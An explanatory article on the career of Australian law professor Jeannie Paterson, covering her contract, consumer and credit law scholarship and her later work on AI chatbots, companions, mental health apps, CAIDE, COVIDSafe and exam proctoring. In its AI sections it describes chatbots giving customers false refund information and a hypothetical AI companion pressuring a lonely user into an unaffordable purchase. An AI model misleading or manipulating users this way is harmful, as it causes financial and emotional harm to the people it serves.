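# The career of Jeannie Marie Paterson in consumer law and AI governance

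## Legal training and work on contract, consumer and banking law

Jeannie Marie Paterson is a professor of law at Melbourne Law School, at the University of Melbourne in Australia. She became known for her work in contract, consumer and credit law, and since 2020 she has directed the university's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE). She co-founded the centre, according to her Melbourne Law School staff page, *Professor Jeannie Paterson*.

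### Education and posts

Paterson earned a Bachelor of Arts and an honours degree in law at the Australian National University in Canberra. She then practised as a solicitor at the commercial firm Mallesons Stephen Jaques (now King & Wood Mallesons), according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong law faculty's biography, *Prof. Jeannie Marie Paterson*. She next moved to Monash University in Melbourne, where she lectured in law and completed a PhD. By 2001 she was publishing on good faith in contracts. Bill Dixon, a Queensland contract scholar, cites her case study of franchising, published that year in the *Australian Business Law Review*.

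In 2009 she was still a senior lecturer at Monash. She moved to Melbourne Law School soon afterwards, since the school's staff list does not include her in its *2009 Research Report* (2009) but does in its *Research Report 2011* (2011). Several collaborators already worked there, including Andrew Robertson, who held a chair and had co-written a contract textbook with her, and Arlen Duke, who had become their third author in 2008. Elise Bant, a private-law scholar with whom Paterson later wrote and edited, had arrived at the school, also in 2008.

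By August 2015 Paterson was an associate professor and had become Associate Dean for the Juris Doctor, Melbourne Law School's graduate law degree. Walsh (2015), in *Melbourne Law School welcomes new Associate Dean for Melbourne JD*, reported that one of her first jobs was to start a review of the degree's curriculum. She continued to teach consumer law at the same time. She later became a full professor. In 2020 she became a Fellow of the Australian Academy of Law, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Jeannie Paterson* page.

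### The doctrines behind the work

Contract law starts from the rule that a signature binds the person who gave it, whether or not they read the document. Most of Paterson's research concerns the doctrines that limit this rule. Her student textbook, *Principles of Contract Law*, groups the main grounds for escaping a contract under two headings, misinformation and abuse of power, according to the chapter plan on Australian Contract Law's page for the book.

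Misinformation includes misleading conduct, which is business conduct that leads people into error or is likely to. The Australian Consumer Law, the national statute that has set businesses' duties to consumers since 2011, bans such conduct even where the business meant no harm and took care. One case in the textbook concerns the internet provider TPG, which advertised broadband in large type at $29.99 a month and disclosed much less prominently that customers also had to rent a home phone line for another $30. In 2013 the High Court, Australia's highest court, held that the advertisements were misleading, although a careful reader would have found the true price. Silence can also mislead when a customer has reason to expect disclosure. Paterson and Bant edited a collection on that problem, *Misleading Silence*, in 2020.

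Abuse of power covers people who may have known the facts but could not judge freely or protect their own interests. Undue influence lets a person undo a transaction that resulted from someone's improper influence over their judgement; the classic example is a follower's gift to a spiritual adviser. Unconscionable conduct is business conduct so far against good conscience that the law forbids it, often because it exploits a weaker party. The doctrines overlap, but courts look mainly at how freely the weaker party consented in undue influence cases, and more at what the stronger party knew and did in unconscionability cases. Claimants often lose. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne*, another case in the textbook, the High Court rejected a claim by a gambler who had lost about $20 million at a casino, because the judges thought he could look after his own interests and did not find that the casino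 had knowingly exploited him.

While all of this concerns how a contract is made, Paterson's early research dealt with one party's use of its powers under an existing contract.

### Good faith in performing contracts

Long-term contracts often let one party make changes during the contract. Paterson's *Implied Fetters on the Exercise of Discretionary Contractual Powers* (2009) uses the examples of a lender who may vary its interest rate, an employer who may award bonuses and a franchisor who may change the standards its franchisees must meet. Each power has a proper use but is tempting to abuse. Instead of following the market, the lender might raise the rate on a single borrower who has missed no payment, to push them out of a loan it has no right to end. The franchisor might change the standards to take over a successful franchisee's territory rather than to improve the system.

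Australian courts below the High Court responded with a general duty of good faith in performing contracts, though the High Court left the question open in 2002. English judges denied that there was a general duty and implied narrower duties instead. Paterson argued that the two approaches impose much the same requirements. In both countries, a party with a contractual power must use it honestly, for a proper purpose and not capriciously or unreasonably, and may have to make inquiries first. In *Paragon Finance v Staunton*, for instance, the English Court of Appeal implied such limits on a lender's control of its interest rates because the lender could otherwise have set an exorbitant rate.

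The usual objection to a contractual duty of good faith is that it creates uncertainty. In 2005, Chief Justice Warren of Victoria warned that commercial morality is too vague to define and that enforcing it would make commerce less certain. Paterson replied that judges were applying a test borrowed from administrative law, not judging the morality of business decisions. Under that test, a court reviews the purpose and reasonableness of a decision but not its merits. Judges also allowed parties to protect their legitimate business interests and were slow to restrict powers of termination. But her survey gave the objection some support, because she found few cases in which a party had breached the duty and cited a court that called the competing descriptions of it "bewildering".

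In *The Standard of Good Faith Performance*, Paterson (2007) raised the basic question of whether the standard comes from the reasonable expectations of the parties or from those of the community. A judge who relies on the parties' expectations stays close to their bargain, while one who relies on the community's may impose a view of decent dealing that neither party agreed to. She explained that good faith had traditionally applied to special relationships such as insurance, and that reformers usually wanted an implied term that would add some duty of fairness and cooperation to the written terms.

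The argument is still contested. In *Good Faith in Contract* (2014), J. W. Carter accepted that good faith underlies contract law but called the Australian position incoherent, and blamed the decisions that had used implied terms to give good faith a more overt role. Susan Kiefel, then a High Court judge, observed in *Good Faith in Contractual Performance* (2015) that most common law systems reject an overarching principle of good faith, although some of their existing doctrines contain parts of it. Neither point fully refutes Paterson's 2009 article, which relied more on how courts decided cases than on the labels they used.

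### Unfair contract terms

One idea from that debate, the legitimate interests of the party who holds the power, is also central to Australia's law on unfair contract terms. That law voids one-sided terms in standard form contracts, which one side drafts and the other can only accept or refuse. Victoria legislated first, in 2003, and its success helped bring about the national law, according to an open textbook from the university librarians' body CAUL. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's economic advisory body, recommended a national ban in 2008. Parliament enacted it in 2010, and it took effect on 1 January 2011, according to Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar.

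Paterson was writing about unfair contract terms before the national rules existed. *The Elements of the Prohibition of Unfair Terms in Consumer Contracts* (Paterson, 2009) grew partly out of research that Victoria's Consumer Credit Fund had paid for, and she presented an earlier version to the state's consumer regulator. The same fund financed *Exploring a Prohibition on Unfair Contract Terms in Consumer Credit Contracts*, a paper on how a ban would work for loans. The second paper's premise is that consumers often do not read long terms or cannot weigh the risks in them, so a signature is poor evidence of real consent and a court has to look at the substance of the deal.

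Under the Australian Consumer Law a term is unfair only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- it would cause a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations under the contract;
- it is not reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it favours;
- it would cause detriment, financial or otherwise, to the other party if someone relied on it.

A court must also consider the term's transparency and the contract as a whole. The statute includes a "grey list" of example terms that may be unfair but are not automatically so.

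A hypothetical phone contract costs $50 a month for 24 months, gives the customer no right to leave early, and allows the company, in the small print, to change its prices whenever it likes. The contract is clearly unbalanced, because the company can rewrite the main promise while the customer can neither alter it nor leave. In *First National Bank*, the leading British case, Lord Bingham said that giving the supplier a "beneficial option or discretion or power" was one way a contract could favour the supplier too heavily.

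The law presumes that the term is not needed to protect the company's legitimate interests unless the company proves that it is. Alexandra Sims, in *Unfair Contract Terms*, welcomed this but worried that judges attached to classical contract theory might not give it proper effect. Our phone company would probably point to its own costs. A real phone company, AAPT, made a similar argument in Victoria. It resold the services of bigger networks, which could impose new terms on it at short notice, so it reserved the right to vary any term of its customers' contracts at any time. Justice Morris held that this did not justify such a broad clause, as *Exploring a Prohibition on Unfair Contract Terms in Consumer Credit Contracts* recounts. The case was decided under the older Victorian test, which referred to good faith where the national test refers to legitimate interests, but the same reasoning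 applies. A clause that passed on actual increases in network charges, gave customers notice and let them leave without charge would be much more likely to be upheld.

If the company raises the price from $50 to $65 a month with 18 months to run, the customer's detriment is the extra $270. The clause is void, the rest of the contract continues, and the price goes back to $50. The customer cannot challenge the $50 price, because the test does not cover a price disclosed at the outset.

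Courts uphold some terms that look harsh. The loan agreement in *First National Bank* kept interest running even after a court gave judgment against the borrower, so a borrower who paid every instalment the court ordered could still owe money. The House of Lords upheld the term under the British regulations. Lord Bingham reasoned that a bank lends expecting to get its principal back with interest, and that the contract would be lopsided without the term.

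Paterson's book *Unfair Contract Terms in Australia* appeared in November 2011, when the courts had had little chance to apply the new law, so she drew on British and Victorian decisions. Eric Halden, in a review reprinted on Thomson Reuters' page for the book, thought it an excellent introduction but noted that several chapters were brief and would have to grow as cases came in. Timothy Woolley (2012), in the *University of Tasmania Law Review*, called the closing analysis arguably the most useful part of the book. In it, Paterson goes through the grey list and other common clauses and considers how each might fare in Australia.

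Woolley also credited her with an original treatment of ambiguous clauses. Courts already read an ambiguous exclusion clause against the party relying on it, and she suggested that they might do the same when judging fairness. Such a reading helps the customer in an individual dispute, but it also makes the clause look less harsh when a regulator wants a court to strike it out for everybody. Woolley was a final-year law student on the journal's editorial board, so his praise should carry less weight than a practitioner's. A less favourable review, which the publisher hosts under the title *Book reviews*, found the book useful but not detailed enough for lawyers in New South Wales, which has had its own Contracts Review Act since 1980.

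Parliament later extended the regime to small businesses, where the question of legitimate interests is harder. In *Unfair terms and legitimate business interests in standard form small business contracts* (2023), Paterson and Hal Bolitho observed that the national competition and financial services regulators had targeted the same clauses that courts had found unfair to consumers: unlimited rights to vary the contract, rigid renewals, and rights to terminate for any default. They added that such clauses may be better justified between businesses. For example, a wholesaler supplying hundreds of cafés on credit might have good reason to stop deliveries at the first missed payment, whereas a gym has little reason to expel a member over one late fee.

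They added that most of the judgments were declarations by agreement. Once a business has conceded, nobody tests its reasons in court, so the decisions are a weak guide to what a business could defend if it fought the case. This is a cautious argument from a scholar whose work mostly favours protection. It has become more important in practice since the regime changed on 9 November 2023, a date that Sladen Legal's *Unfair Contract Terms What we can learn from the decided cases* treats as a turning point. A business that uses an unfair term now risks a financial penalty as well as losing the term.

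### Textbooks, credit and banking

Paterson has co-written textbooks on much of this law. *Principles of Contract Law*, which she wrote with Robertson and, from 2008, Duke, reached its sixth edition in 2020. The fifth edition has 42 chapters, from the making of an agreement to illegality. It covers good faith under implied terms and has a separate part on consumer guarantees and unfair terms, so students learn about consumer statutes as part of general contract law. She also co-wrote *Corones' Australian Consumer Law* (2019) and, with Bolitho and Nicola Howell, *Duggan and Lanyon on Consumer Credit Law* (2020).

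Her articles on banking, like her work on good faith, deal with lenders and borrowers, but they usually involve a third person as well. In 2020 she and Bant wrote about mortgage brokers, who advise the borrower but take a commission from the lender. A royal commission into misconduct in banking had criticised that conflict in its 2019 final report. Since January 2021 brokers have had a statutory duty to act in the borrower's best interests.

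*Banks, Authorised Push Payment Scams and Models for Compensation* (2025) concerns scams in which a third person, a fraudster, deceives a bank customer into transferring money, perhaps to an account the customer believes belongs to their builder. Because the customer authorised the payment, the rules that make a bank refund a thief's withdrawal do not apply, and the customer bears the loss unless another rule shifts it. Britain has required payment firms since October 2024 to reimburse most victims up to a cap, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Australia's scams legislation of February 2025 instead ties compensation to fault, so a bank covered by it pays if it has failed in its duties to prevent, detect or respond to scams.

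*Vitiated Consent Beyond the Courts*, a 2026 article that the University of Melbourne lists among her recent work, concerns redress for coerced debt through the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. Coerced debt is borrowing that someone, typically an abusive partner, has forced or tricked another person into. The borrower's consent is defective, as in cases of duress and undue influence, but the bank that made the loan may have known nothing about the partner's wrongdoing, and the borrower has to show why the bank should bear the consequences. Few people in that position can afford to sue. The Authority is a free ombudsman scheme for disputes with financial firms, which takes account of legal principles but decides each complaint on what is fair in all the circumstances.

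## How she applies consumer and contract law to AI

In 2020 Paterson published two articles that extended her earlier work to data-driven business, one on unfair trading and the other on consent to the use of personal data. Both concern firms that know a great deal about their customers and design the screens on which those customers make decisions, though neither article is mainly about AI. Her later work on chatbots and AI companions deals with the same imbalance between firms and customers.

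### Unfair trading and consent to data use

In *Should Australia Introduce a Prohibition on Unfair Trading?* (2021, first published online in 2020), Paterson and Bant dealt with what they called predatory business systems. These are businesses that, by design or in operation, target vulnerable consumers and offer them costly products that do not suit their needs. The concern came partly from products of doubtful value that firms had sold in marginalised communities, and partly from digital marketing, because a firm with enough data can pick out susceptible people far more accurately than a door-to-door seller could.

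Australia already had broad bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct, but critics doubted that they could cover such systems. For example, a subscription might take 30 seconds to start and half a day to cancel. Every statement on the website may be true, so the business has misled nobody. The cancellation clause may look reasonable on paper and so be hard to challenge as an unfair contract term. And most judges would not call a nuisance that costs each customer $15 a month unconscionable.

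Parliament has now legislated for that gap with a general ban on unfair trading, which it passed on 2 July 2026 and which starts on 1 July 2027, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *ACL updates* (2026) says the ban targets conduct that falls between the existing rules on misleading conduct, unconscionable conduct and unfair contract terms. A business will break the new rule if it manipulates consumers or unreasonably distorts their decisions, and causes them detriment, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Australia introduces new unfair trading practices laws* (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 58, 2025-26* (2026) notes that the bill expressly covers manipulation through interface design and default settings, and that it mainly protects individual consumers.

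The idea of banning unfair conduct is much older than Paterson's article. The Reid Committee recommended a ban in 1997, and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, renewed the push in September 2022, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Paterson sat on an expert panel about how a ban might work at the Consumer Policy Research Centre's event *Imagining an Unfair Trading Prohibition*.

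The ban may matter for AI because it does not require a false statement. An online shop could use software that guesses a customer's mood and shows its offers when the customer seems upset. In *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* (2025), an essay written before the ban passed, Paterson thought such advertising would probably go beyond strategic marketing and already be unlawful. She also quoted Peggy Valcke and colleagues, who doubt that traditional consumer law can define exactly where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. The difficulty remains under the new ban because courts will have to decide which distortions are unreasonable.

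The other 2020 article, *Consumer Privacy and Consent*, followed an ACCC inquiry into digital platforms that had recommended stronger consent rules in the Privacy Act, along with stronger consumer protection. Clifford and Paterson (2020) thought reform was timely and placed it within a long scholarly debate over how much consent can do for consumers and what other protections it needs.

Clicking "I agree" is weak consent, as is signing a standard form contract, because people rarely read the terms and cannot negotiate them. Users who share data also cannot foresee what a company might infer from it. A year of location records from a weather app, for example, might reveal where someone worships or which clinic they visit. A shorter notice in plainer language would be easier to read, but users still could not negotiate the terms or foresee the inferences. The equivalent of the law on unfair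 contract terms would be a limit on what the company may do with the records, whatever the user clicked.

### Misleading conduct by machines

Consumer law deals most easily with AI when a machine gives a customer false information. The best-known case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided in 2024. According to *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, Mr Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death. The chatbot replied that he could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of his ticket being issued. He booked at the ordinary price, intending to claim the difference later. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy did not cover requests made after travel, although its representative accepted that the chatbot had given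 him misleading information.

Air Canada argued, as the tribunal paraphrased it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the information customers got from its website, according to *When AI Speaks for Itself* by the law firm Bennett Jones. The firm adds a practical reason not to hold the software responsible, which is that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot compensate anyone.

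Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation. According to BD&P's *AI Conversations & Chatbot Accountability Under Scrutiny*, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. An Australian passenger relying on the ban on misleading conduct would have to prove that the statement was misleading and caused their loss, but not that the airline owed them a duty of care or was negligent. This is an advantage in a dispute about software, because negligence would depend on how the airline had chosen, tested and monitored its chatbot, and the airline would hold nearly all the evidence.

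Paterson gives two reasons for holding a business liable for misleading conduct even when it meant no harm. The conduct still injures the customer, and liability encourages the business to take more care. The rule also suits chatbots particularly well because they have no intentions. If liability depended on an intention to deceive, a company could escape some of it by replacing its sales staff with software.

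The Air Canada case is an imperfect guide to newer systems. According to the legal directory Best Lawyers, a spokesperson for the airline said it had developed the chatbot before generative AI. A scripted chatbot will normally make the same mistake with every customer who asks the same question, but one built on a large language model may invent a refund policy for a single customer and answer correctly when a regulator asks a week later. The business is no less liable, but a customer who did not save the conversation may struggle to prove what it contained. Proof is even harder when software ranks products or sets personalised prices, because the customer may never suspect a problem.

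Her main answer to this problem is transparency, the subject of her 2023 article *Misleading AI*. Paterson argues that disclosure duties let individuals and advocacy groups find out when and how firms are using software that claims to detect emotions. But this does not show why a system produced a particular result, which claimants often need to prove.

She also applies the rules on misleading conduct to what an AI system appears to be. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, has more than three million Instagram followers, and Lu do Magalu has more than fourteen million. A human influencer must disclose a sponsor because the payment may have affected the recommendation. Paterson reasons that a business should likewise disclose that its influencer is artificial, since a follower may buy a face cream believing that a real person has used and liked it. She would extend the duty to artificial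 influencers that promote only a lifestyle. She answers the objection that this harms nobody by arguing that misleading people is itself a wrong, because it treats them as a means to another person's ends. This argument is stronger in ethics than in a claim for damages, because a follower who has bought nothing will usually have no loss to recover.

However, disclosure may not work. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found that people attributed feelings to ELIZA, his early chatbot, even after he told them it was only a program. If users trust their emotional impressions over a warning, a business can comply with every disclosure rule and still leave them mistaken. Paterson concludes that there should perhaps be very compelling reasons for using such technology in sensitive dealings with people.

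### Who pays when an AI service fails

A passenger's claim against an airline does not settle whether the airline can recover its loss from the company that supplied the chatbot. Paterson discussed these contracts between businesses in a May 2026 lecture. According to Melbourne Law School's *Contractual Liability for AI Agents and Assistants* (2026), she sought to show that existing contract law can deal convincingly with the harm caused when AI does not perform as expected. She was responding to a worry that AI's unusual features might prevent people from getting compensation from the firms that develop or deploy it. The University of Melbourne also lists her 2026 book chapter on the subject, *Liability and Limitation for AI Services*, and her earlier chapter on the wider field, *Regulating Generative AI in Australia* (2025).

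A contract claim over an AI system can succeed without anyone explaining what happened inside the model. For example, a retailer might license a chatbot that wrongly promises 400 customers refunds of $50 each, and honour them at a cost of $20,000. If the developer promised that the chatbot would state the refund policy accurately, the retailer only has to show that it did not. If the developer promised only to take reasonable care, the retailer has to examine how the developer built and tested the system, and the opacity of AI becomes a serious obstacle. Much therefore depends on the wording of the promise, which the developer usually writes.

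The developer has probably also limited its liability. If the contract caps damages at a year's fees of $6,000, the retailer bears the other $14,000. In her lecture, Paterson considered how far firms should be able to limit liability by contract when AI carries an inherent risk of error. The developer can fairly argue that no language model is free of errors and that its price reflects this. The retailer can reply that the developer knows more about the errors and can do more to reduce them. For a small business on a standard form contract, the legitimate interests test for unfair contract terms offers a way to decide. A moderate cap might pass, but a clause that excluded liability even for faults the developer already knew about would be harder to defend.

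Paterson also spoke about what she called the "horizontal" influence of government guidance, meaning its effect on firms' liability for AI harms. Guidance on testing an AI system may not be directly binding, but a judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could compare the developer's testing with what the guidance recommends. Ignoring the guidance might therefore increase a firm's risk of being held liable.

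One objection to relying on contract and consumer law is that they mostly operate after the harm is done. The prospect of liability gives firms a reason to prevent mistakes, as Paterson argues, but only if customers notice the mistakes and somebody pursues them. The objection is not very serious for a $50 refund, since money repairs the loss, but it is much more serious when people confide in software or turn to it in a crisis.

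### Undue influence and AI companions

Replika is an app that sells artificial companionship. Users choose a companion's appearance and broad personality, then exchange messages with it, sometimes for years. If the company describes the product accurately and discloses that the companion is software, the rules on misleading conduct have little to apply to. A user might still come to trust the companion enough to follow its advice about money.

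In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) consider whether undue influence, an old doctrine of private law, can help address the influence of AI systems. The doctrine is difficult to apply because courts have generally used it for influence between humans, while an AI system is not sentient and pursues human-set purposes without understanding them.

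In the usual case, a claimant shows that they trusted someone who gained influence over them. If the claimant then made a large gift or a bargain that ordinary motives do not explain, the court presumes that it resulted from that influence. The stronger party must then prove that the claimant acted freely, often by showing that the claimant had independent advice.

Suppose a man has talked to his AI companion every night for two years, and it persuades him to spend $3,000 he cannot afford on a lifetime subscription. A spiritual adviser who accepts a follower's gift is both the person trusted and the person who benefits. Here, the man trusted the companion, which is not a legal person and received nothing, while the money went to a company whose staff he had never confided in.

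The doctrine still has an advantage over unconscionable conduct. It depends mainly on the weaker party's consent, so the software's lack of motive matters less. In an unconscionability case, the company could argue, much as the casino did in *Kakavas*, that none of its staff knew about this customer's weakness. A court might also treat the companion's influence as the company's own, because the company chose the purposes its software serves. The user would then have to prove that the companion had affected his judgement, which could be difficult because many people enjoy such products while knowing what they are.

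In her 2025 essay Paterson argued that consumer law already protects users from an AI companion that pressures them to act against their own interests for the company's benefit. Beyond that, she accepted that the law "currently has little to say" if the company discloses that the companion is artificial and the product performs as promoted. Her example was Replika's software updates. She did not question the changes the company made in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence, but frequent updates also erased the personalities of some companions and distressed their users. She observed that some users do not seem to understand that a supplier can vary this kind of companion at will. Paterson had studied this power to vary a product since her work on lenders and franchisors, but the existing remedies suit companions poorly, because a court can calculate what a price rise has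 cost a phone customer but has no comparable way to value a lost personality.

Paterson also disagrees with John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, about whether a companion deceives its user by appearing to care. Danaher argues that a robot that presents itself as having feelings involves no significant deception, because people never have direct access to one another's feelings and only respond to outward signs. Paterson replies that people have some idea of what lies behind another person's signs because they share the experience of being human, but most have no such idea about an AI system. Her reply depends on what users understand, and she accepts that the legal answer may change as their understanding does.

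Software that reads emotions could increase an AI companion's influence, but much of it is based on poor science. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found in a review that the facial expressions people commonly associate with particular emotions do not capture the variety of ways faces move in everyday life. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew a facial analysis tool meant to infer emotions, and the European Union's AI Act bans emotion detection in workplaces and schools. Paterson is also concerned about systems that could recognise emotions accurately, because they would have considerable influence over people's behaviour. She acknowledges that this ability might make a companion more supportive, but still questions whether anyone should build it.

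Paterson is cautious about bans in general. Lawmakers seldom prohibit something merely because it offends a moral norm, and critics call such prohibitions paternalistic. She thinks this criticism is weaker when people do not understand what they are dealing with or have little choice about it.

### Mental health chatbots

Both conditions are common among people who seek help from a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment with a therapist. Paterson had examined the privacy and consumer protection practices of mental health apps in a 2023 report for CAIDE with S. M. Ananthapadmanaban. In her 2025 essay, she acknowledged that the apps respond to a real shortage of care and that many providers want to offer cheap, personalised support. But researchers had not yet shown that the products work, and regulators of medical products commonly classed them as low risk and supervised them lightly.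 She also worried that cheap automation would draw money away from human therapists.

Some users know that these chatbots are software and, for that reason, mistakenly credit them with superhuman insight. Wysa, one of the apps, promotes its chatbot as able to "listen and respond intelligently" to users' thoughts and emotions. A notice that the therapist is an AI does not correct this mistake and might even encourage it.

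Companies now sell specialised therapy chatbots directly to consumers, but growing numbers of people instead use AI companions and general-purpose generative AI for support. Reports have linked such products to self-harm, which has led to calls for stronger regulation. In *AI Mental Health Support and the Case for Distributed Networked Regulation* (2026), a 75-page book from Cambridge University Press, Paterson argues that no single body of law could provide a response that is both effective and palatable. She instead proposes distributed networked regulation, which would govern the technology through several connected bodies of law and regulators.

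Suppose, for example, that an app promises to relieve anxiety and shares its users' messages with advertisers. A consumer regulator could act if the promise is misleading, a privacy regulator could act on the sharing of messages, and a medical products regulator could assess whether the app is safe and effective enough to treat anyone. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no health claims would largely fall outside medical rules that depend on a product's stated purpose, but its maker would still have duties under consumer and privacy law. The network also partly addresses the complaint that consumer law acts too late, because a medical regulator can demand evidence before a product goes on sale.

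In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argue instead that regulators should treat any language model that performs therapy-like functions as a medical device and hold it to standards of safety, transparency and accountability. One advantage is that a single regulator would be clearly responsible, and a company could not avoid the rules by calling its product a wellness companion. The proposal is most persuasive for products that companies design or promote as therapy. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that helps the same person with a tax return and a panic attack, since the regulator would have to decide how much of the system to test and what to do each time the developer updated it.

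Paterson's approach handles that variety better, but having several regulators can leave gaps if each assumes that a problem belongs to another. The United States has a similar problem. Some states have regulated the use of AI in clinical care and others the technology itself, and consumers' protection varies from state to state. Unlike this patchwork, her proposal would connect the regulators and bodies of law. Whether that would work in practice depends on matters such as who receives a complaint first, whether the regulators may share what they learn, and which of them must act when a user is in danger.

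Paterson is also involved in Youth AI, a project meant to build the governance, services and systems for using AI tools safely in more than 170 centres of headspace, Australia's youth mental health network. Orygen, a youth mental health organisation in Melbourne, announced a $3 million federal grant for the project in *'Next gen' care* (2024). Dominic Dwyer of Orygen leads the team that won the grant. The University of Canberra's *Youth AI* page dates the project from January 2025 to December 2028 and lists Paterson among fourteen co-investigators, most of them from other fields. Young people will use these tools through an established health service, which can check the tools beforehand and offer a human clinician if they fail, safeguards that are missing when someone confides in a general-purpose chatbot at home.

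## Founding and directing the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

Paterson's work on AI has coincided with her time running CAIDE, which the University of Melbourne launched on Monday 30 March 2020, as Australia entered its first pandemic lockdown. Alan Finkel, then the country's Chief Scientist, gave the launch address by video. (Finkel's official web page gives the date as Monday 20 March, but that day was a Friday.)

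The faculties of law, engineering, arts and science set up the centre. Paterson co-directed it with Tim Miller, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems can explain their decisions to people. Some practical problems involve both their fields. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for instance, a lawyer can work out what reasons the bank must give the applicant, and a computer scientist can work out what reasons the software is able to produce.

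"It is not enough to talk about fairness and accountability in the abstract," Paterson said in the University of Melbourne's *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*. She argued that a society has to be clear about which values it wants to protect before it can reform its laws. She pointed to the pandemic, when governments' use of digital technology for social control had obvious benefits for public health but also posed obvious threats to privacy and autonomy.

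In *AI on my device, not in the cloud*, Finkel (2020) complained that his phone sent nearly every clever task to a distant server, where companies could identify and track him. He hoped that phones would eventually be powerful enough to do the work themselves. That would keep more personal data out of companies' hands but do less about the problems Paterson studies, since a chatbot that runs entirely on a customer's phone can still mislead or manipulate them.

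### The first year

The centre began with a small staff. Adam Lodders, who had worked on data policy in the Victorian premier's department, managed its academic programs, and Gabby Bush ran events and outreach. Three research fellows in digital ethics came from the computing school: Simon Coghlan, a moral philosopher and veterinarian; Marc Cheong, a data scientist; and Kobi Leins, whose doctorate was on the law of nanotechnology weapons.

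CAIDE's *Annual Report 2020* gives a total of 11 peer-reviewed papers but lists slightly more. They include Paterson's articles on unfair trading and on consent to data use, and work on explainable AI, living robots and violence against animals in video games. Some of this research probably began before the centre existed, so the total is a better guide to which researchers the centre had brought together than to how much research it had prompted.

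Staff also made three submissions to federal government inquiries, on a national AI plan, Australia's AI capabilities and reform of the Privacy Act. According to CAIDE's *EOY Report 2021*, the Attorney-General's discussion paper on privacy quoted the centre's submission three times and cited it 37 times. Officials had evidently read the submission closely, though they did not necessarily agree with it.

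Paterson designed and taught the centre's main subject, AI, Ethics and the Law. In its first semester, 168 undergraduates from science, arts and biomedicine took it. Software developers, lawyers and disability advocates gave guest talks, and doctoral students from several faculties worked as tutors. A university grant of $20,000 paid for teaching tools, including short programs that let students who had never studied computing see how bias arises in code. In November the centre opened an online summer academy for 33 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. Sixteen came from arts disciplines, seven from law and seven from computer science.

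### The COVIDSafe contact-tracing app

The Australian government released COVIDSafe, a voluntary phone app, about four weeks after the centre's launch. The app used Bluetooth to detect other phones running it and recorded the ID of any phone that stayed close for long enough. A user who caught COVID-19 could then choose to share the record so that their contacts could be traced.

In *Scrutinising COVIDSafe*, Lodders and Paterson (2020) sought a framework for evaluating contact-tracing apps. Their standard was proportionality, under which an app's design, deployment and governance should be proportionate to its purpose. Privacy was only one of the issues they considered. Effectiveness also matters under this standard, because even a small intrusion is hard to justify if the app identifies few contacts.

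By October 2020, Lodders and Paterson had reported in a draft paper, *Opt-in didn't work for digital contact tracing in Australia*, that people downloaded Australia's contact tracing app six million times in its first month, but that use fell well short of the target of 40% of the population. The app also worked poorly on Apple phones. When a second wave hit Victoria, reaching 686 new cases a day in early August, state health officials found the app of little use and relied on lockdowns and curfews.

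Low uptake disproportionately reduces the effectiveness of an app like this, because it can detect an encounter only if both people are running it. If 40% of the population used the app and people mixed at random, it could detect about 16% of encounters (0.4 × 0.4). With six million users, a little under a quarter of Australians, it could detect between 5% and 6%.

For the time being, Lodders and Paterson decided against an obvious remedy, which was to have the app trace everyone who did not opt out. People tend to leave defaults alone, and if 80% did so, the app could in principle detect 64% of encounters. But Lodders and Paterson argued that such a default is persuasive only when the product works and its operators handle the data fairly. Apple and Google, which control the phones' operating systems, would also have to support it.

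They also called a purely voluntary approach "misguided". They thought governments should at least discuss whether people might accept some loss of privacy in return for more freedom of movement, since public health orders were already confining people to their homes without their consent. In her article on consent with Clifford, Paterson had considered whether clicking "I agree" protects the person who clicks, but with contact tracing, one person's refusal also reduces everyone else's protection.

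Lodders and Paterson cited a survey in which 78% of Australians supported the use of mobile phone data for contact tracing and surveillance. The survey is weak evidence about COVIDSafe because the researchers published it on 9 April, before the app existed. Later research better supports their caution about an opt-out default, which would have enrolled millions more people in the app. Selby (2021), in *The Efficacy, Equity and Externalities of Australia's COVIDSafe App*, concluded that unresolved problems with the app's efficacy and fairness, together with its negative effects on privacy and cybersecurity, had kept it from making a significant positive contribution.

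### Software that supervises exams

The lockdowns closed exam halls, and many universities turned to software that supervises students at home. In a 2020 poll, 54% of educational institutions were using it. Some students called it creepy and protested. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2020) examined the ethics of these products in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?*, a philosophical essay released as a preprint in November 2020 and published in 2021.

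The student first installs a program or browser extension and gives it control of the camera and microphone. Depending on the product and the university's settings, the software may record the screen, block other browser tabs and analyse the student's typing. The student holds an identity card up to the camera so that a supervisor can compare the photograph with their face, and may have to turn the device in a full circle to show the room. During the exam, a machine learning system trained on video of earlier candidates raises a "red flag" when it detects movements that tend to accompany cheating, such as repeated glances away from the screen. A person reviews the flag during the exam or afterwards. Recordings typically stay on a server for weeks or months.

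The essay applies values drawn mostly from AI ethics: academic integrity, fairness, avoidance of harm, transparency, privacy, autonomy, liberty and trust, and accountability. Academic integrity counts in the software's favour, because cheating devalues a degree and leaves honest students to choose between their principles and their class ranking. Fairness counts both for and against it. Remote exams help parents, students who live far away and those with limited mobility, but a student with a poor internet connection may lose an exam because of a momentary dropout. The software may also flag disabled or neurodivergent students for movements that are normal for them.

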